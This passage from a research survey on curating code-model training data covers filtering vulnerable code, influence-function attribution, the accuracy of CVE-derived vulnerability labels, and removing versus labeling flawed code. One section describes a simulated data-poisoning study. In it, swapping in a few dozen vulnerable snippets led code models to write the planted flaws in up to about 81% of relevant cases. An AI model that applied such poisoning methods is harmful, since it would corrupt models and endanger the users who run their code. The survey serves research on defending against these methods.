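| Correctness | 1,120 | 1,880 | 1,280 | −32% |
| All types | 62,715 | 73,251 | 22,466 | −69% |

Issues of all types fell by 69%, while security issues fell by 45%, from about 5,030 to 2,760. The 45% reduction is substantial for a method that only deletes files, but the second model still produced security issues after fine-tuning on data in which Semgrep could find none.

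Some of these flaws probably come from pretraining, which the experiment did not change. DeepSeek had already trained the model on 2 trillion tokens, most of them code, and Improta and colleagues had no access to that data. Each fine-tuning example had at most 1,024 tokens, so together they came to less than 0.25% of that amount. The starting model already produced about as many security issues as the model fine-tuned on the full data. The experiment shows that filtering the last stage of training can reduce flaws, but it can't show how many would disappear if DeepSeek filtered the pretraining data too.

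The maintainability issues are harder to explain. Two kinds, method calls without parentheses and `if` statements whose branches do the same thing, were common in the first model's output but rare in its training data. Yet maintainability issues fell by 71% after filtering. Perhaps a few bad examples had a disproportionate effect, or perhaps filtering changed the model's behavior more generally.

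### One tool as filter and judge

Semgrep both selected the functions to remove and graded the results. The second model was trained only on code that passes Semgrep, so one would expect more of its output to pass too, but the security of that output may not have improved by as much.

Suppose Semgrep flags the injectable invoice query when the formatted string is inside the call to `db.execute`, but misses it when a separate function builds the string. Filtering would remove the first form from the training data and keep the second. A model trained on the filtered data could then write the second form instead of the first, and its score would improve even though its code was just as vulnerable.

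Improta and colleagues checked 400 of Semgrep's reports by hand and judged 97.75% of them correct. This suggests that few of the reports were false alarms, but the check did not measure how many flaws Semgrep missed. Testing the generated programs with a different analyser or real attacks would have given more independent evidence.

Improta and colleagues also did not control for the amount of data. The second model was trained on 5.8% fewer functions, for correspondingly fewer steps. Training a third model with the same number of functions removed at random would have shown whether this mattered. The smaller dataset seems unlikely to explain a drop from 5.85% to 2.16%, but smaller differences could come from chance variation between training runs, and they compared only one model of each kind. The large number of test functions reduces uncertainty about these two models, but not about what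 a second run would produce.

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Clean Code, Better Models*, kept the training sets the same size by rewriting flawed functions instead of deleting them. They used a language model to remove code smells from CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions from GitHub. They then fine-tuned three models, with 6.7 to 16 billion parameters, once on the original Python functions and once on the rewritten ones, and had each model write 1,000 functions. Training on the rewritten functions reduced the number of smells from 159 to 62 in one model, 167 to 34 in another and 154 to 26 in the third.

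The effect appeared in three larger models, so it is less likely to be an accident of one training run. However, the study again used SonarQube both to define the smells and to count them. Most of the smells concerned names, and one repair only renamed a function from `Eq` to `equality`. The models may also have learned to imitate the style of the language model that did the rewriting. The experiment shows that fine-tuning data affects coding habits, but it didn't measure security.

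Xia and Alalfi (2025) studied security in *Taught by the Flawed*, but their evidence is weak. They used Bandit, a static analyser for Python, to remove 6,965 of the 113,811 functions in a training set. They then trained one copy of CodeT5, a small code model, on the full set and another on the filtered set, and tested each with only five prompts. They ran each prompt three times, but the outputs were identical, so the repeats added no evidence.

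Most of the output was unusable, so it can't usefully be called secure or insecure. Asked to run a shell command, for example, the model trained on the full data repeated the same two lines 54 times and never ran anything. The clearest difference was on a prompt to look up a user in a database. The model trained on the full data built its query by string formatting, while the other model used placeholders, though its query repeated the username condition many times and needed correction. One pair of outputs could easily differ by chance, and Xia and Alalfi call the evidence weak.

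### Adding vulnerable examples in measured doses

If flawed training code causes flawed output, more of it should cause more flaws. Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* by simulating data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a training set. They collected short pieces of Python with English descriptions and wrote a safe equivalent for each of the 255 vulnerable ones. They could then replace safe code with vulnerable code without changing the description or the number of examples.

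The changes were often tiny. For instance, replacing `smtplib.SMTP_SSL()` with `smtplib.SMTP()` makes a program send email without encryption. Cotroneo and colleagues replaced between 5 and 40 examples at a time, or 0.7% to 5.8% of the training data. Then they gave each model 100 new descriptions of tasks that invite a vulnerability, split about evenly among three groups of weaknesses.

With no vulnerable examples in their training data, none of the three models wrote vulnerable code. With 20, CodeT5+, a 220-million-parameter model pretrained on public code, wrote the planted type of vulnerability in 33% to 41% of the relevant cases. CodeBERT, another pretrained model, did so in 12% to 33%, and a model that Cotroneo and colleagues trained from scratch stayed below 10%. In the two pretrained models, the rate rose by an average of 5.3 percentage points for every five added examples, and the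 highest rate in any run was about 81%.

This experiment has two advantages over the filtering studies. Each vulnerable example replaced a safe one for the same task, so the amount of data didn't change. Human reviewers, rather than an analyser, judged the output independently and then resolved their few disagreements.

The headline comparison of 6% poison with 81% vulnerable output needs care because most of the training data concerned unrelated tasks. Two of the three groups had only 73 vulnerable examples each, and the test used 33 descriptions from each of these groups, leaving 40 for training, which is also the maximum dose. At that dose, probably every relevant training example in those groups was vulnerable, so a model that learns the usual way to do each task would be expected to write mostly vulnerable code. For a curator, the share of flawed examples among code for the same task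 probably matters more than their share of the corpus.

Without poisoning, CodeT5+ and CodeBERT produced no insecure code, though they had presumably seen some in pretraining. A few hundred safe examples were enough to keep it out of their answers. But the snippets were very short, the models were small and old, and the test descriptions closely resembled the training ones. Improta and colleagues asked for a much wider range of functions, and the flaws persisted.

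### Influence functions

Retraining a model once for every suspicious file would take far too much compute. Influence functions are an attempt to predict the result without retraining, by estimating how the loss on one piece of text would change if a particular training example had slightly more weight.

Let z be a training file, y an insecure piece of code that the model wrote, and L(z) and L(y) the model's losses on them. The influence of the file on the output is

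I(z, y) = − ∇L(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the file, a list that gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. ∇L(y) is the same for the insecure output. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying ∇L(z) by H⁻¹, the inverse of H, estimates how far the file would move the parameters. They move less in directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving them there raises the average loss more. The raised T means multiplying the resulting list by ∇L(y) entry by entry and adding the products.

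To derive the formula, suppose training minimises J + εL(z), where J is the average loss and ε is a small extra weight on the file z. At the minimum, ∇J + ε∇L(z) = 0. A small increase in ε therefore moves the parameters by −H⁻¹∇L(z) per unit of weight, where H is the Hessian of J. The dot product of this movement with ∇L(y) is the influence, or the change in the loss on the output y per unit of weight. A negative influence means that the file made the insecure output more likely.

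The earlier corpus with three injectable queries and one with placeholders is small enough to check by hand. Give the model a single parameter θ, and let the probability of the injectable query be p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Training leads to p = 3/4, as before. The gradient is −1/4 for an injectable file and 3/4 for the file with placeholders, and H = p(1 − p) = 3/16. If y is another injectable query, the influences are

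injectable file: −(−1/4)(16/3)(−1/4) = −1/3
placeholder file: −(−1/4)(16/3)(3/4) = 1

Each file has a weight of 1/4 in the average, so the predicted effect of deleting one is −1/4 times its influence. Deleting an injectable file should therefore raise the loss on the injectable query by about 0.083. Retraining without the file would give p = 2/3 and raise the loss by 0.118. The estimate has the right sign but is about 30% too small, because the formula assumes a tiny change and deleting one file removes a quarter of the corpus.

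### The problem of the inverse Hessian

A real model has far too many parameters for this calculation. With m parameters, the Hessian has m² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of m³ operations. For the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder, the Hessian would have about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ entries, which would take up nearly seven million terabytes at four bytes each.

Researchers therefore use approximations. A common one is K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats each layer of the network separately and replaces its part of the Hessian with a product of two much smaller tables. For a layer with 2,048 by 2,048 parameters, this reduces about 18 trillion entries to 8 million. However, K-FAC ignores interactions between layers and simplifies those within each layer.

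The derivation also assumes that the model is at a well-behaved minimum, which is generally not true of large neural networks. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (Quinzan, Munir and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute about this. Basu and colleagues argued in 2020 that influence functions are unreliable in deep networks. Bae and colleagues replied in 2022 that influence functions usefully approximate how the model would respond to a file if it also had to stay close to its present predictions and parameters. For a curator, this differs from knowing what would happen after retraining from scratch without the file.

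Some methods leave out the Hessian and compare only gradients. Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) do this in *Influcoder* because estimates of the inverse Hessian can be unstable. They tested how well several attribution methods found 66 toxic examples hidden among 10,000 conversations. LESS, a gradient method that doesn't use the Hessian, scored 0.659, where 1 is perfect. DataInf, which approximates the inverse Hessian, scored 0.152, lower than ordinary word matching at 0.292. However, DataInf did better than word matching at tracing factual statements.

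Gradient methods are also slow. LESS took about 80 minutes to process the 10,000 conversations for a model with a billion parameters. At that rate, processing the 4.4 million functions in the experiment by Improta and colleagues would take more than three weeks, and pretraining datasets are usually larger.

### Attribution applied to code

*Towards Trustworthy LLMs for Code* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed tracing insecure output back to the training files responsible for it. The paper noted that influence functions and other gradient methods had shown promise elsewhere, but that nobody had tested how well they worked on code.

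Quinzan and colleagues have since used influence functions on code for a different purpose. Their method, CodeSIFT, tests whether any prompts in a batch lead a model to write insecure code. The model answers each prompt, and CodeSIFT calculates the size of H⁻¹∇L for the answer, which estimates how far the parameters would have to move to fit it. It then tests statistically whether the average size is higher than for a batch of harmless prompts.

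The experiments used three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and 800 handwritten prompts, half of them designed to produce a vulnerability. Quinzan and colleagues report AUROC, here the probability that a contaminated batch scores higher than a clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. On prompts about logins and access rights, CodeSIFT scored close to 1 when 40% to 50% of the batch was malicious. On prompts about cloud services and networks, its best scores were between 0.88 and 0.98, depending on the model. CodeSIFT performed worse when batches were small or contained few malicious prompts.

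CodeSIFT can suggest that an answer is unusual for a model, but it can't identify the training file the model learned it from, because its score involves only the output, whereas the influence formula compares a training file with an output. Quinzan and colleagues also didn't have the models' training data, so they estimated the Hessian from 100 samples of The Stack v2.

CodeSIFT also assumes that insecure code is a small and unusual part of what the model learned, which is why Quinzan and colleagues expect insecure answers to score high. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that models write insecure code because it is common in their training data. If a flaw is the normal way to write something, as with the unguarded `malloc` calls, answers containing it should not score high. The method may therefore be least useful for the flaws that models pick up most easily.

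Even a curator with the training data would have to choose an attribution method, and the choice matters a great deal. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on five tasks, including coding, using seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods relied on gradients, the model's internal activity, similarity in meaning as measured by a separate model, or shared words alone. For each model and task, they ranked 1,000 training documents by estimated influence.

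Rankings of the documents based on gradients had almost no correlation with rankings based on similarity in meaning. Adding the Hessian to a gradient method also changed the order so much that the correlation with plain gradients was negligible, although one method's scores could often predict which of two documents the other would rank higher. The pattern was similar across models. Two curators who used different methods to find and delete the thousand files "most responsible" for an injectable query could therefore delete mostly different files.

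Disagreement alone doesn't show which method, if any, is right. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that the methods capture different kinds of influence and that combining them may give a more complete account. They also warn that someone could pick whichever method supports a claim they already want to make. A fair test for insecure code would be to delete the files each method ranks highest, retrain the model, and compare the number of flaws in its output with the number after deleting the same amount of code at random. Neither Quinzan and colleagues nor Schoenegger and Roth ran such a test.

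## How accurate are labels derived from CVE records?

Many labels derived from CVE records are wrong, because a record usually doesn't identify the faulty code and researchers make mistakes when they try to work it out. In the largest audit so far, between 57% and 81% of the functions labeled vulnerable had a real defect. CVE records ought to give better labels than a static analyser's warnings, since every record begins with a flaw that somebody found and reported.

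BigVul, a widely used dataset of C and C++ functions, was labeled by the usual method. According to *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023), its builders followed links from a CVE database to fix commits. They labeled a function vulnerable if a fix commit changed any of its lines, and labeled all the other functions in the same files non-vulnerable. In DiverseVul, a larger dataset from 2023, every changed function is also labeled vulnerable.

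### Finding the right commit

Most CVE records do not lead to any code. To build VulSpot, a dataset updated monthly, Ouchebara and Dupont (2026), in *Beyond the Diff*, downloaded all 404,454 CVE records. Only 30,773 (7.6%) had a reference tagged as a patch that led to a commit on GitHub or the Linux kernel's site. Many of the rest presumably concern closed-source products. This is one reason CVE labels cover so little of a corpus like The Stack v2.

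When a CVE record leads to a commit, that commit is usually a real security fix. For *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues, 2026), two security experts checked 200 commits from a collection that merges many earlier datasets, and a third settled their disagreements. The experts judged 91.1% of the supposed fixes with a CVE number to be real security fixes, compared with 28.8% of those without one. The second figure rises to 66.7% if repairs to risky code that nobody could plausibly exploit also count.

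Many of the supposed fixes without a CVE number come from keyword searches. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give an example in *CleanVul* of a computer game commit that was wrongly picked out as a security fix. Its message mentioned an "attack peaceful towns validation check", which matched a search for "attack".

Links from CVE records can also be wrong. Croft and colleagues found that BigVul had traced most reports about Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, to the wrong place, because Chromium's main repository isn't on GitHub. Chromium supplies 36% of BigVul's vulnerable functions.

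### Functions that changed for other reasons

A commit that fixes a vulnerability often changes several functions, only one of which may have been vulnerable. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes a commit that fixed CVE-2019-11922 in the compression library zstd. The commit changed four functions, so BigVul labels all four as vulnerable. One of them wrote a byte to memory without first checking that there was room. In the other three, the developer had only added debugging messages.

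Other edits are needed because of the repair. For example, a developer may have to pass a function the size of a buffer to stop it from writing past the end, and then change every function that calls it. Li and colleagues classified 136 changes in supposed security fixes that did not repair a vulnerability. Changes to tests made up 41% and ordinary bug fixes 38%. Most of the others adapted code elsewhere to the repair.

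Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, measured how often such edits lead to wrong labels. Two researchers independently examined 100 functions labeled vulnerable from each of three datasets. They judged that 39 of the BigVul functions, 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul were the source of a vulnerability. Devign's labels come from commits that its builders found by keyword search and checked by hand, not from CVE records.

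Risse and colleagues also recorded why each label was wrong, which makes it possible to separate the two steps. In BigVul, 13 of the 100 functions came from a commit that the dataset had wrongly identified as a fix, and in DiverseVul only one did. The share of correct labels is the share of functions from real fixes multiplied by the share of those functions that were at fault:

BigVul: 0.87 × 0.45 ≈ 0.39
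DiverseVul: 0.99 × 0.66 ≈ 0.65

In both datasets, far more errors come from choosing the function than from choosing the commit, so CVE labels are much more reliable for whole commits than for single functions.

### Flaws that depend on the caller

Even a correct label may depend on code outside the function. Risse and colleagues give an example from TensorFlow Lite, a machine learning library, where a function that divides data into equal parts contains this line:

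```c
const int slice_size = input_size / num_splits;
```

The program crashes if `num_splits` is zero, and this flaw was recorded as CVE-2021-29599. The same code would be harmless if every caller ensured that `num_splits` was at least one, so nobody can tell from the function alone whether it is vulnerable.

The same was true of all 151 real vulnerabilities in the sample. Most depended on the arguments that callers passed or on what another function did. Risse and colleagues then tried to imagine a program in which each of 90 functions labeled secure would be vulnerable, and they succeeded for 82.

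A "vulnerable" tag on such a function therefore depends partly on the surrounding program, which the model can't see. A model trained on the tag may learn to avoid a division that is safe in most programs. This is less of a problem with fix pairs, because adding a check for zero seldom does harm, even where callers already have one.

### Types that are wrong or out of date

Curators who want to label code by type of flaw also need the CWE type to be correct. In *R+R*, Yadav and Wilson (2025) checked 68 functions from a dataset that combines BigVul with CVEfixes, a similar collection. Only 30 clearly had a flaw of the labeled type. Of those 30, 21 also included all the code needed to understand the flaw and its repair. Two kinds of memory error accounted for 62 of the 68 functions. The sample had only one example of SQL injection and two of path traversal, so the result may not hold for those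 flaws.

Some CWE types are wrong because the function has nothing to do with the vulnerability. BigVul and CVEfixes also sometimes disagree on the type because the National Vulnerability Database revised an entry after one of them had copied it. When Yadav and Wilson ignored the types, they found 265 additional duplicates among the 6,776 training examples, with identical code and repairs but different CWE numbers.

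A CVE record can give the wrong type of flaw. The record for the zstd flaw classifies it as a race condition (CWE-362), a fault in the timing of simultaneous operations. When Zhang and Chen's system reproduced the flaw, the cause was the missing check for room in memory. A model trained on the record's label would learn to associate that code with a race condition instead.

### Code that nobody changed

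Most functions in these datasets are labeled safe, and those labels have the weakest support. In VulSpot's C and C++ data, 93% of the functions labeled safe are ones that a fix commit did not change. Some of them have flaws that nobody had found yet. Croft and colleagues cite earlier work by Croft that found at least twice as many of these hidden vulnerabilities as known ones in one dataset. At that rate, the vulnerable labels would cover at most a third of the vulnerable functions.

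Contradictions between datasets reveal some of the errors. Zhang and Chen compared functions in BigVul, DiverseVul and a third dataset, PrimeVul, ignoring comments and spacing. Of 25,807 distinct functions labeled vulnerable, 2,707 (10.5%) were also labeled non-vulnerable, usually in one of the other datasets.

The repaired version of a function can also be vulnerable. VulSpot includes 14,891 C and C++ functions paired with their repaired versions, and about 9% of the repaired versions needed another patch for a later CVE. The later flaws may be unrelated to the original ones, but in those pairs, a model trained to prefer the repaired version would still be learning from code with a documented vulnerability.

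### Why the hand checks disagree

Croft and colleagues produced the best-known estimate, that 20% to 71% of vulnerability labels are wrong. Two reviewers examined 70 functions labeled vulnerable from each of several datasets. They found errors in 20% of Devign's labels, 46% of BigVul's and 71% of those in D2A, whose labels come from a static analyser. Of these three figures, only BigVul's applies to labels from CVE records.

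Other reviewers have reached very different figures for the same datasets. The share of correct labels in BigVul is 54% according to Croft and colleagues, 39% according to Risse and colleagues and 25% in an audit by Yizheng Chen and colleagues. For Devign, estimates range from 24% to 80%. The estimates differ partly because the samples were small and partly because the reviewers used different rules for judging a label correct. Croft and colleagues accepted a label if the change was relevant to the reported vulnerability, and they counted unclear cases as correct. Risse and colleagues required the function to be the source of the flaw, so they rejected functions that only called a vulnerable one.

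Zhang and Chen found that the 70 BigVul functions in the Croft sample were all in the Risse sample too, so the two sets of judgments can be compared directly. They agree on 77% of the functions. Chance alone would produce 49% agreement, given how often each team accepted a label. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect:

κ = (0.77 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.55

Two careful teams disagreed on the labels for nearly one function in four. This limits how accurate anyone can show the labels to be, unless people agree on what "vulnerable function" means.

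### Stricter rules

One remedy is to keep only the labels that are easiest to justify. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) built PrimeVul by merging four datasets, including BigVul and DiverseVul, and applying two labeling rules. Under OneFunc, a function counts as vulnerable if it is the only one that a security fix changed. Under NVDCheck, it counts if the vulnerability's description in the National Vulnerability Database names it, or if the description names its file and the fix changed no other function in that file.

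Three reviewers checked samples of 50 functions and found 86% of the OneFunc labels and 92% of the NVDCheck labels correct. In similar checks of the older datasets with automatic labels, between 25% and 60% of labels were correct. PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable functions, fewer than BigVul alone, because it leaves out every fix where the rules don't identify a specific function. This probably excludes complicated vulnerabilities more often than simple ones.

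Li and colleagues had a language model read each changed function with its commit message and decide whether the change repaired a vulnerability. Additional rules removed changes such as edits to tests. This raised the share of correct labels in their dataset, CleanVul, from 28.7% to 90.6%. The method doesn't need a CVE record, so it can use the many fixes that never received one. However, CleanVul is small, with 8,198 functions including the safe ones.

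### Running the code to check the labels

Reading a function doesn't always show whether it has a flaw, so Zhang and Chen had AI agents try to trigger the flaws. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 5, examined all 35,849 functions labeled vulnerable in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. For each function, the agent looked up the fix commit, recovered the version of the project from just before the fix and worked out what the flaw might be. Then it tried to build the project and write an input that would trigger the flaw. If it couldn't build the whole project, it ran the function in a small test program that kept the original checks and calling conditions.

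Once an input worked, the agent ran it on the versions before and after the fix, with the same settings and fault detection. In the zstd case, the agent's first attempt was a false alarm because its own test program had made the faulty write. It eventually found an input that made the old library write one byte past the end of a 192-byte buffer, while the fixed library returned an error message. A trace showed that the write happened in one of the four labeled functions, so the agent confirmed that label and corrected the other three.

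A failed attack doesn't prove that a function is safe, since the agent may have tried the wrong inputs. To correct a label, the agent had to show that the function and the disputed line had run, that its tools could have detected the suspected flaw, and that it had the complete source code. It also needed a reason from the source code for rejecting the label, such as an existing check that handled the dangerous input. When the evidence fell short, the function stayed undecided. The outcomes were:

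| | BigVul | PrimeVul | DiverseVul | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions labeled vulnerable | 10,900 | 6,004 | 18,945 | 35,849 |
| Confirmed | 40.5% | 92.2% | 55.7% | 57.2% |
| Corrected to non-vulnerable | 43.4% | 1.4% | 10.6% | 19.0% |
| Undecided | 13.6% | 6.2% | 32.3% | 22.3% |
| Not measured | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Possible share of true labels | 40–57% | 92–99% | 56–89% | 57–81% |

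The last row shows the results of two assumptions about the unresolved functions. If none of them is vulnerable, only the confirmed labels are correct, or 57.2% of the total. If all of them are vulnerable, 57.2 + 22.3 + 1.5 = 81.0% of the labels are correct. BigVul and PrimeVul differ so much that an overall average describes neither well. PrimeVul's stricter rules still work well in this much larger test.

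The overall range also somewhat overstates accuracy, because the datasets overlap and most of the repeated functions are confirmed. Counting each distinct function once gives 15,890 confirmed and 6,774 corrected out of 30,980, or a range of 51% to 78%.

To check the agents, two reviewers judged a random sample of 581 cases without knowing what the agents had decided. They supported 90% to 92% of the confirmations, depending on the dataset, and 93% to 99% of the corrections. If the unsupported confirmations were all wrong, the lower end of the overall range would fall from 57% to about 52%. However, the reviewers were Zhang and Chen themselves, and they relied on the inputs and logs that the agents had produced. The agents agreed with Risse and colleagues on 71 of 92 BigVul functions, about as often as the two human teams agreed with each other.

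Most of the disagreements with Risse and colleagues were over functions that the agents confirmed and the human reviewers considered secure. The agents accepted any real defect in the function, even if it wasn't the one in the CVE record, and they didn't have to show that an attacker could reach it. That standard is loose for a security database, but it may suit training better, since code that writes past the end of a buffer is a bad example even if nobody reported it.

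The audit also found damaged data. One BigVul entry has only 23 lines of a 129-line function, and the missing part contains the flaw. A model that used this entry would be trained on harmless code labeled as vulnerable.

Checking each function took about 20 minutes of agent time and cost $1.67, or roughly $60,000 in total. That is affordable for a fine-tuning set but far too expensive for a corpus with hundreds of millions of files.

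### What corrected labels did to detectors

Zhang and Chen tested the effect of the corrections on five detectors, which are models trained to classify functions as vulnerable or not. They report F1, a score that combines precision (the share of flagged functions that really carry the label) with recall (the share of labeled functions that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

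All five detectors scored lower when tested on the corrected labels without retraining. F1 fell by between 0.04 and 0.27 on BigVul and by between 0.05 and 0.09 on DiverseVul. LineVul's F1 on BigVul dropped from 0.86 to 0.59, as its precision fell from 91% to 47%. Many of the functions it had seemed to flag correctly were wrongly labeled vulnerable, and it had learned to flag them from other wrong labels.

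Retraining on the corrected labels raised F1 for four of the five detectors on each dataset, but three of the four gains on BigVul reversed when Zhang and Chen removed the relabeled functions from the test set and changed nothing else. LineVul's F1 had risen from 0.59 to 0.66 on the full test set. Without the relabeled functions, the original LineVul scored 0.79 and the retrained one 0.71. The retrained model had learned to stop flagging the relabeled functions, but it missed more of the real vulnerabilities. One possible reason for the reversals is that correction left BigVul with fewer than half as many vulnerable examples to learn from. On DiverseVul, all four retrained detectors still outscored the originals after the relabeled functions were removed. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be chance.

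Ding and colleagues found an even larger drop with StarCoder2. Its F1 was 0.68 when they trained and tested it on BigVul, but 0.03 when they tested the same model on PrimeVul. Training on PrimeVul raised F1 only to 0.18. Better labels are only part of the explanation, because PrimeVul also removes duplicates and tests models on newer code than they were trained on.

A detector can score well on BigVul without analyzing what the code does. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only the word counts of each function. Its F1 was 0.86 on BigVul, where the best published detector reached 0.96, but only 0.11 on DiverseVul. A code model trained with BigVul's labels could similarly learn to associate "vulnerable" with a project's vocabulary instead of its coding mistakes.

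Loose and colleagues found that adding less reliable labels can hurt a model's performance. They trained a large model to recognize security fixes, first only on fixes with CVE numbers, then with tens of thousands of other commits added, whose fixes had no CVE numbers. F1 hardly changed, but the model missed more fixes when it was allowed very few false alarms. Its performance recovered only when the training set also included fixes with CVE numbers from other programming languages.

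### Confidence tiers instead of a filter

PrimeVul discards doubtful labels, so its users can't decide for themselves how much doubt to accept. VulSpot, which Ouchebara and Dupont released in November 2026, gives each vulnerable function a confidence tier:

- **High:** the commit changed no other function, or the CVE description names this one.
- **Medium:** the commit changed several files, but this was the only function it changed in its own file.
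- **Low:** the commit changed several functions in the file, and its message names this one.

VulSpot doesn't label any other changed function as vulnerable. If the repair of the invoice query also changed a function in another file, the invoice function would be in the medium tier, unless the CVE description named it. A curator could delete only code with high-confidence labels but add warning tags to code in all three tiers, since a mistaken tag does less harm than a mistaken deletion.

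Of VulSpot's 15,932 vulnerable C and C++ functions, 81% are in the high tier, 17% in the medium tier and 3% in the low tier. Across all 21 programming languages, 61% are in the high tier. Ouchebara and Dupont have not yet checked the tiers by hand. The high tier's rules resemble PrimeVul's, so its accuracy may be similar, but the accuracy of the medium and low tiers is unknown.

VulSpot also addresses a problem with labels for individual lines. Datasets usually mark the lines that a fix deleted or changed, but about a third of the C and C++ fixes only add code, so there are no lines to mark. For example, the path traversal flaw in the file server can be fixed by adding a check without changing any existing line. VulSpot links the new check to the existing statement it protects. It finds a location for 99.3% of the functions where the usual method marks nothing, though some of these links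 are based only on a shared variable name.

### More records and less checking

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which many of these datasets draw on, no longer tries to analyse every CVE record. NIST, the US standards agency that runs it, used to add details such as severity scores and lists of affected products to all records, a step called enrichment. NIST (2026) announced in April that it would prioritise the vulnerabilities with the greatest potential for widespread harm. It still lists the others, but with the status "not scheduled for immediate enrichment".

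CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST enriched almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still fell behind, so it moved the unenriched records from before March 2026 to the "Not Scheduled" category. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," said Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

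A change in how NIST handles revisions may affect labels as much as the backlog does. NIST used to reanalyse every enriched record that someone later modified, but now does so only if it knows that the change materially affects its own data, so wrong CWE types could last longer. VulSpot finds fix commits through the patch tags in the NVD's data, so it would miss any new record that lacks them.

The number of new CVEs has since grown. FIRST, an international association of security teams, forecast 66,000 CVEs for 2026. The total passed that in September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026). It had exceeded 100,000 by mid-November, according to Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026). At its 2025 pace, NIST could enrich well under half of these CVEs.

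AI accounts for some of the increase. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and the types of vulnerabilities found. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* that the flaws AI discovers are more likely to let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. The longer-term growth also has other causes. The Linux kernel's developers began assigning their own CVE numbers in February 2024 and have since issued thousands a year. The kernel now supplies 75% of VulSpot's vulnerable C and C++ functions, so a model trained on the full set would mostly learn about mistakes in one project.

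AI's effect on the quality of the records is much less clear than its effect on their number. An AI system that finds a flaw can often provide the faulty line and an input that triggers it, which would make a far better label than most records allow. These details improve labels only if the CNA publishes them, which it doesn't have to do. In August, NIST asked for public advice on modernising its vulnerability database, and Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* by proposing four structural changes to rebuild the CVE system.

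## Is it better to remove flawed code or to label it?

Neither method is clearly better for code. In experiments on ordinary text, labeling often gave safer output than removal, but mostly when the labels were also used at inference. The most direct comparison on code looked at style, and removal produced cleaner programs. Both methods do little when the labels miss most of the flaws, as labels from CVE records do.

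### What the model learns from each

If flawed code is removed, the model isn't trained to write it. Users also don't have to remember to supply a label.

The main argument for labeling is that deleting flawed code also discards sound code. A model that has never seen a query vulnerable to injection may also be worse at spotting one, which matters because programmers ask models to review and repair code as well as write it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues argued in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) that undesirable text should stay in the training data as long as the model learns not to imitate it.

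Labeling of this kind is metadata conditioning. Ordinary training teaches the model p(code), the probability of each piece of code. With a label c in front of each piece, the model learns p(code | c), and the two are related by

p(code) = Σ p(c) · p(code | c)

where the sum runs over the possible labels. In the earlier four-query corpus, the injectable form has a probability of 1 after the warning and 0 after the other label.

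If the user gives no label, the result depends on how the curators trained the model:

- If every training file had a label, a prompt without one is unfamiliar and the model may do badly.
- If the model also learned to predict the labels, it can produce one itself. It would choose the warning three times out of four and then write the injectable query, so the overall rate is back at 3/4.
- If only flawed code had a label, a bare prompt looks like the start of sound code, and the model writes placeholders by default.

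The third design seems the safest for users who know nothing about the labels, although undiscovered flaws still pass as sound code.

### Good and bad lines of Python

Korbak and colleagues compared removal with labeling on three tasks, one of which was writing Python that follows PEP 8, the language's style guide. They trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on 1.5 million Python files. A style checker scored each line by its number of violations per character.

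To label code, they put a "good" or "bad" token before every line, depending on its score. Labels on single lines or sentences worked much better than one label for a whole document. When the labeled model wrote code, it started from the "good" token. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), adds that the model could write more "good" tokens before new lines, but the "bad" token was blocked. To remove flawed code, they dropped files with a poor average score and repeated the remaining files to keep the amount of training the same.

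Removing flawed code led to the fewest style violations, and labeling it led to the second fewest. The two measures of general ability gave conflicting results. The model trained with flawed code removed produced output that differed most from that of Codex, a much larger code model, which suggests a loss of ability. But on the HumanEval programming problems, with 100 attempts at each, it was the only altered model to match the ordinarily trained one, and the model trained on labeled code did worse.

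On offensive language, labeling was the best method and cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The paper's general preference for labeling therefore has more support from its text tasks than from its code task. The code result is also hard to generalize to security, because a style violation is usually visible in the line, whereas a vulnerability may depend on a function elsewhere. Removal was applied to whole files and labeling to lines, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. As in the Semgrep filtering experiment, the same tool assigned the labels and scored the output.

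The timing result was more consistent. On all three tasks, a model that had labels throughout pretraining did better than one that received the same kind of feedback only in the last half or the last tenth.

### Dropping the label before the end

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) found a way to train a model with labels so that it also works without them. They put the source's web address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each page for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. They computed the loss only on the page itself, so the model was not trained to predict addresses.

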